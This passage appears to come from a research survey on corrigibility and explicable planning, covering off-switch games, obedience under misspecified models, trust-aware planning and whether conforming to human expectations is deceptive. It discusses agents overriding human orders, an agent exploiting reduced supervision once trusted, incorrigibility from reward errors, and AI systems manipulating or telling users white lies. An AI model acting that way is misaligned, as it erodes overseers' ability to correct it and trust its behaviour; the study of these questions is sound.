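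If the human is rational and knows the action's value, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than its other options. The human stops the action only when it would do harm, so being switched off prevents a loss. Waiting is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, and has no advantage when the robot is certain.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot is uncertain about the human's preferences, but the same calculation works when it is uncertain about a risk. Suppose the agent can only take the direct path or leave. Compared with leaving, the direct path gains 30 points if p is zero and loses 32.3 if p is 0.1. An agent that gives the human's model, p = 0.1, a 10% chance of being right expects to gain 23.8 points by taking the path. If it could first ask a human who knew the truth, it would expect to gain 27, because it would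 leave if p were 0.1. An agent that is certain p is zero would expect no benefit from asking even this human.

A real human also raises false alarms. Suppose they object whenever the path is dangerous, and also in a share f of the cases when it is safe. The agent then expects 27(1 − f) points from asking, which is more than 23.8 only if f is below about 12%. If the agent gave the human's model a 20% chance of being right, it could accept false alarms in up to about 27% of safe cases.

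Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version of this trade-off. If the robot's belief about the action's value has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π̇] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π̇ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value increases, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions depend strongly on the action's real value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human irrationality.

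The case for deference thus depends on whether the human's objection is evidence of danger. Someone who objects because they saw the agent slip near the wumpus probably would not have objected if it had never slipped. Someone who thinks all robots are clumsy would object either way, so the agent learns nothing about p from their objection. The two people may hold the same M_R^H, so to tell them apart the agent would have to ask why they are worried.

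Often the human and the agent each know something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that wants to run code to delete files. The human knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

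| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by running code for version 1.0 without asking, which loses 1 at worst, and asking only about the other code. Always deferring is therefore not the best policy here, even though the human is perfectly rational.

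Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can safely make every decision. This condition is hard to meet when a robot and a person share a room, because the robot may know more about its motors and the person more about the floor. In some of Garber and colleagues' games, telling the human more means that the agent's best policy is to defer less.

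Unlike these two models, *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes a cost for asking and another for checking a proposal. If the agent asks only when it has private evidence of a problem, the human can take the question as a warning. If it asks every time, the human can't distinguish good proposals from bad ones and may stop a good one.

### When the agent's model leaves something out

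*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the human wants, then acts on its own estimate. If the human sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is right, the ideal version of the second robot gets more reward on average, but it must sometimes disobey to do so.

This advantage can disappear if the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten features that the human cared about, a robot whose model lacked some of them obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a fully obedient robot. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the fully obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a model with too many features.

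The cave example shows how leaving a possibility out of the agent's model leads to disobedience. Suppose the agent knows the coin is worth 30 and its model fixes p at zero. No setting of this model makes leaving at once the best plan, so the agent can only interpret an order to leave as a mistake. If the model allowed other values of p, the agent could interpret the same order as a sign of danger.

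Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period and records how often its model, fitted to a single order, would have led it to obey that order. If this share is well below 1, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. With a test period of ten orders, a robot using the test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

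The simulated humans knew what they wanted and made only random errors. A human with a false belief about the agent makes the same error repeatedly, so their orders could fail the test even if the agent's model is complete. The test detects that the human and the agent disagree, but it can't show which of them is wrong.

Errors in the agent's model can also undermine the off-switch argument. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's mistake in the reward function removes the agent's incentive to follow a shutdown command. He argues for agents that would obey such commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

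### The cost of deferring to every fear

An agent that gives way whenever someone is afraid may accomplish very little. If ten people watched it and each independently raised a false alarm on 10% of safe runs, an agent that stopped at any objection would complete about 35% of those runs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. They conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

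Milli and colleagues accept that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but want them to err towards obedience while their models remain unreliable. How far they should err depends on what other plans are available. If the agent in the cave can only take the direct path or leave, it should leave once the human has about a 48% chance of being right. If it can also take the detour, full obedience has the higher average return only when that chance is above 99%.

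These thresholds also depend on how bad an accident would be. If the penalty for an encounter were 1,000 points instead of 100, the agent should give up the direct path once the human had about a 4% chance of being right, and leave at once when that chance exceeded about 20%.

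## What the human learns when the agent conforms

A person who works beside an agent sees many runs and can change their mind. Supporters of explicable behaviour expect conforming to build trust over time. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a conforming agent also gives up some return at every encounter, while an odd-looking plan surprises people most the first time. In their model, there is a fixed chance at each repetition that the human stops minding. If that chance is 20%, the total surprise over any number of runs is at most five times the surprise of the first, while the return lost by conforming keeps growing.

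Someone who is no longer surprised to see a robot at the edge of a cliff may still believe that it could fall. Whether conforming preserves a false belief depends on the evidence the human sees.

### Learning from safe runs

Suppose that someone watching the simplified cave thinks p, the chance of an encounter on each step beside the wumpus, is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1. It is really 0. A safe step is certain if p is 0 and 90% likely if p is 0.1, so after n safe steps the human's probability that p is 0 is

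1 / (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

Five direct paths contain 15 such steps and raise this probability from 50% to about 83%. Five detours contain five steps and raise it to about 63%. If the agent leaves at once all five times, the probability stays at 50%, because the agent never goes near the wumpus.

A human who thinks p is as likely to be 0 as not expects the detour. They start to expect the direct path once they are about 80% sure that p is 0, which takes five observations of the agent on the direct path or 14 of it on the detour. Conforming by taking the detour therefore gives the human much less evidence each time, so the agent has to keep conforming for longer.

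A human who is nearly certain of the danger learns nothing when the agent conforms. Someone who gives p = 0 less than about a 0.9% chance expects the agent to leave at once. If the agent always does so, it loses 30 points per run and the belief never changes. Someone who gives p = 0 a 2% chance expects the detour, and 51 safe detours would persuade them.

The agent loses 8 points on each detour, so conforming to the human who starts at even odds loses it 112 points before their expectation changes. Suppose an explanation takes time and attention worth 50 points. If the human accepts it, the avoided detours save more than that by the seventh run. If there is only an even chance of acceptance, this takes 13 runs on average, almost as many as the human would need to learn the same thing from the detours.

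The agent could also take the direct path until the human is convinced. This carries no penalty in the agent's model, although the first five runs look wrong to the human. But if the agent is mistaken and p is 0.1, it has a 79% chance of meeting the wumpus during those five runs.

Changing the surroundings also takes effort only once. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a restaurant robot that cannot pass between two tables, although customers expect it to. Two barriers would make customers expect the route it actually takes. In the cave, a fence along the direct path would make it safe in both models, but the human would learn nothing about how reliably the agent moves.

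Safe runs can also mislead the human. If p is really 0.1, as in case B, five detours in a row have a 59% chance of being uneventful. The human who started at even odds would then be 63% sure that there is no danger. An agent that conforms in case B can correct this belief only by having an accident, though one is enough.

### Learning from the agent's choices

This calculation assumes that the human learns only from what happens to the agent. The human may also ask why the agent chose that path. If they think the agent knows p and is only pursuing its reward, a departure suggests that it has reason to avoid the wumpus.

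Suppose the human thinks the agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(0.1 × the plan's expected return), so better plans are more likely but not certain. After one safe run, someone who started at even odds would give p = 0 these probabilities:

| What the agent did | Human learns only from the outcome | Human also learns from the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 58% | 98% |
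| Detour | 53% | 41% |
| Left at once | 50% | 6% |

When the agent conforms, this human's belief becomes less accurate. One departure makes them almost sure of a danger that doesn't exist, and even a safe detour leaves them more worried than before. A single run along the direct path, which they did not expect, corrects the belief almost completely.

The result depends on the human not knowing that the agent conforms. If they knew, they would realise that the agent would do what they expected whether p was 0 or 0.1, so they would learn nothing about p from its choice.

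### Planning for a belief that changes

In *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021), the agent anticipates what the human will infer from its behaviour. In the paper's example, a robot collects valuables from a burning building. The robot is sensitive to heat, but its supervisor doesn't know this and expects it to take the shortest route. When the robot starts with an item that lets it avoid a long corridor near the fire, the supervisor may guess that it is avoiding heat, and would then expect it to go around the next hot passage too. The robot's best plan crosses that passage because the passage is short, but this would confuse the supervisor. The robot therefore takes a small detour, which is consistent with what its first move suggested.

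Hanni and Zhang represent the human's belief as a probability distribution over possible models of the agent. After each action, the human gives more weight to models in which the agent would have acted that way. The explicability of a plan with T actions is

E(π) = (1/T) Σₜ Σ_M P(aₜ | M) · bₜ(M)

Here bₜ(M) is the probability the human gives to model M at step t, and P(aₜ | M) is how strongly they would expect action aₜ at that step if M were correct. The agent maximises this score minus a weighted plan cost. An early surprising action can be worthwhile if it leads the human to expect the rest of the plan.

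The same reasoning applies across runs in the cave. At even odds, the human from the table gives the detour a 39% chance on the first run and the direct path 34%, so the detour is more explicable to an agent that considers only this run. But after the agent takes the direct path once, the human gives it a 65% chance of doing so again. Over two runs, the direct path has an average score of 50%, compared with 40% for the detour.

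Hanni and Zhang first tested the method on block-stacking problems with 16 possible models of the robot. Over ten problems in a row, the simulated human's belief gradually moved towards the true model, but more slowly when observations were noisy. In four other problems, the new plans cost no more than the optimal ones, while ordinary explicable plans cost more.

They then showed 60 people the schedule of a taxi, one pickup at a time. The taxi had to fetch four of eight guests, and the more distant ones paid double. The researchers said that it was early morning, to suggest light traffic, and that the taxi had current traffic information. Traffic was in fact heavy. Each participant saw one of three schedules:

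| Schedule | Guests collected | Payoff | What participants concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Two distant, two near | 5.2 | Mixed views about the traffic |
| Explicable | Four distant | −2.4 | Traffic was light |
| Active explicable | One distant, three near | 4.2 | Traffic was heavy |

The explicable schedule left people with the wrong belief, and the taxi lost money by following that schedule. This is direct evidence that conforming can convey a falsehood. But the participants knew that the taxi had information they lacked, which gave them a reason to learn from its choices. People who think a robot is clumsy may not assume that it knows how clumsy it is. The study also didn't test beliefs about chance, because the hidden fact was the state of the roads and the method's actions are deterministic.

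Participants reported a lower workload with the active schedule than with the optimal one (p = 0.016). The difference between the active and explicable schedules (p = 0.064) is significant only at the 0.10 threshold that Hanni and Zhang set.

### Conforming until the human trusts the agent

Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, propose that a robot conform early on and follow its own best plan once its supervisor trusts it. The supervisor can either watch the robot and stop it if it does something unexpected, or spend the time on other work. The more they trust the robot, the less often they watch.

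The robot plans with an MDP whose states are levels of trust. At each level it has a task and can choose between plans that match the supervisor's expectations to different degrees:

- If the plan is fully explicable, trust rises by one level.
- If the plan is not fully explicable but the supervisor isn't watching, trust also rises, because they see only that the robot finished the task.
- If they are watching, trust stays the same or falls, and a more surprising plan is more likely to lower it.

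The robot also incurs a penalty if the supervisor stops it before it finishes. In most of the four-level settings that Zahedi and colleagues tried, the best policy was to conform at the lower two levels and take the optimal plan at the upper two. In a Mars scenario, an astronaut doesn't know that a rover can carry several samples at once. The rover conformed at all but the highest level, and its expected long-run cost was 179, compared with 416 if it always conformed.

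Zahedi and colleagues then ran a ten-round game with 79 people, nearly all of them students. In each round, participants either watched the robot or earned extra points by labelling images. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the last round averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with one that chose between the two kinds of plan at random, and 0.39 with one that always followed its optimal plan. Trust rose faster with a robot that always conformed than with the trust-aware robot, but the difference was not significant.

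The average total cost was 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the one that always conformed. Most of this gap probably comes from the task at the highest level of trust, where the explicable plan had a cost of 500 and the optimal one 19. A robot that kept conforming there incurred the cost of 500 every round. The experiment supports the order of the strategy, but the size of the gap depends on the costs the researchers chose.

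The model updates the human's trust but not their belief about the dynamics. In the cave, an agent that conformed by leaving at once could reach the highest of four trust levels after three runs without the human seeing any evidence about p. It could then take the direct path because the human had mostly stopped watching. Zahedi and colleagues estimated from the other participants' choices that people watched 72% of the time at the lowest trust level and 23% at the highest.

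This is dangerous if the agent is wrong about p, since it would run a 27% risk just when the human was least likely to stop it. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's model is correct, but for cases where it might not be, they suggest attaching a large penalty to failures that happen while nobody is watching, so that the robot does not aim for complete trust.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

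Even an observer who sees the agent follow its own best plan many times may be unable to predict what it will do in other settings. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer. They assume that an AI system chooses what is best according to an internal model, and that this model correctly predicts the outcome of each choice in the familiar setting.

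In their example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Two internal models make the same predictions about both treatments for ordinary patients. But if another drug fixes a patient's blood pressure, one model gives a 20% chance of a good outcome with A and 80% with B, while the other gives 80% with A and 40% with B. The observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose for this patient, because both models fit everything it has done so far.

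Sometimes an observer can rule a choice out. In the simplest case, they can be sure that the system will prefer B to A at a fixed blood pressure z if

P_B(good, z) > P_A(good, z) + 1 − P_A(z)

P_B(good, z) is how often patients on B had both a good outcome and that blood pressure, and P_A(z) is how often patients on A had that blood pressure. The observer counts only B's recorded successes, but assumes A would have worked for every patient whose blood pressure was different. In the example, this gives 0.4 for B and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for A, so the observer can't rule out A. The test is easier to pass if the new situation was already common in the data.

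Bellot and colleagues show that watching the system in several environments narrows the range of possible predictions. But if the observer knows that something about a variable will change and not how, they cannot rule out any choice, however much past behaviour they have seen.

For the human in the cave, a hundred safe runs on a dry floor would be good evidence about dry floors, but would not show whether the agent's model allows for wet ones. Conforming makes prediction harder still. Bellot and colleagues' analysis requires data on every available choice, and an agent that always leaves at once provides data on only one. The analysis also requires the observer to know roughly what the agent is maximising. If the agent's real objective could bear any relation to the observed one, the observer can't use its behaviour to rule out any choice elsewhere. A person who doesn't know that an agent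 is partly trying to match their expectations could misjudge its objective.

### Is conforming honest?

An agent that conforms to a belief it considers false acts as if that belief were true. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, warn that a machine with a model of a person's mind can use it to manipulate them. They argue that misleading a person may help the machine achieve a goal they share, so manipulation can occur even without malice or a mistake about the person's values. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily.

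One defence of conforming is that it is a courtesy and asserts nothing. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an AI lie as a false statement selected strongly for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. A detour isn't a statement, and the agent is the one that has to travel farther. Similarly, a driver who slows down for a nervous passenger doesn't claim that the car is unsafe at higher speeds.

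But an agent can also deceive through its behaviour alone. Sreedharan and colleagues describe plans in which a robot makes a false goal look more likely than its real one, for instance by heading towards the false goal for as long as it can. A planner that conforms doesn't choose a route in order to strengthen a false belief, but the taxi study shows that it can have this effect, and a designer who knows this can't call the effect accidental. Explicable planning also doesn't require what the agent's actions suggest to agree with M_R, although *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* requires this of everything the agent says.

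Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people about several ways of misleading a teammate during a search and rescue. In the case closest to conforming, which involves no communication, one teammate has no key to a door and blocks the other's route, forcing them to unlock that door and take a longer way round. Participants were ambivalent when a human did this to a human and more favourable when a robot did it to a human. About 60% approved when a human did it to a robot. Approval fell if the teammate would later find out.

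These answers are only a loose guide to how people would judge conforming. The trick left the misled teammate worse off, whereas an agent that conforms in case A leaves itself worse off. Participants also rated a statement that described the trick as "untrue information", although nobody said anything, so some may have been judging a lie rather than the trick.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati also compare machines with doctors, who have sometimes withheld the truth for a patient's good. They note that support for this practice has fallen, and that it harms trust once patients know about it. A doctor's silence is meant to end when the patient recovers and can make decisions again. Relationships between people and machines generally have no such end point, and an agent that always conforms may keep its human mistaken indefinitely.

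The agent could avoid much of the problem by saying that it is taking the longer route because the human seems to expect it. The human would then have no reason to treat the detour as evidence of danger, and could tell the agent not to take it. Unlike an explanation, this doesn't require the human to accept that p is 0. But if the human asks whether the direct path is dangerous and the agent says yes to justify its detour, it has made a false statement and the defence no longer applies.

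In case B, the agent needs to disclose the risk as well as its motive. An agent with a safety bound of 0.9 takes the detour, which the human thinks is safe, and runs a 10% risk of an encounter. If it said only that it chose this route to suit the human, it would leave out that risk, which is the fact they most need. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite a 2004 case in which a court found against a surgeon who had not mentioned a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation if she had known.
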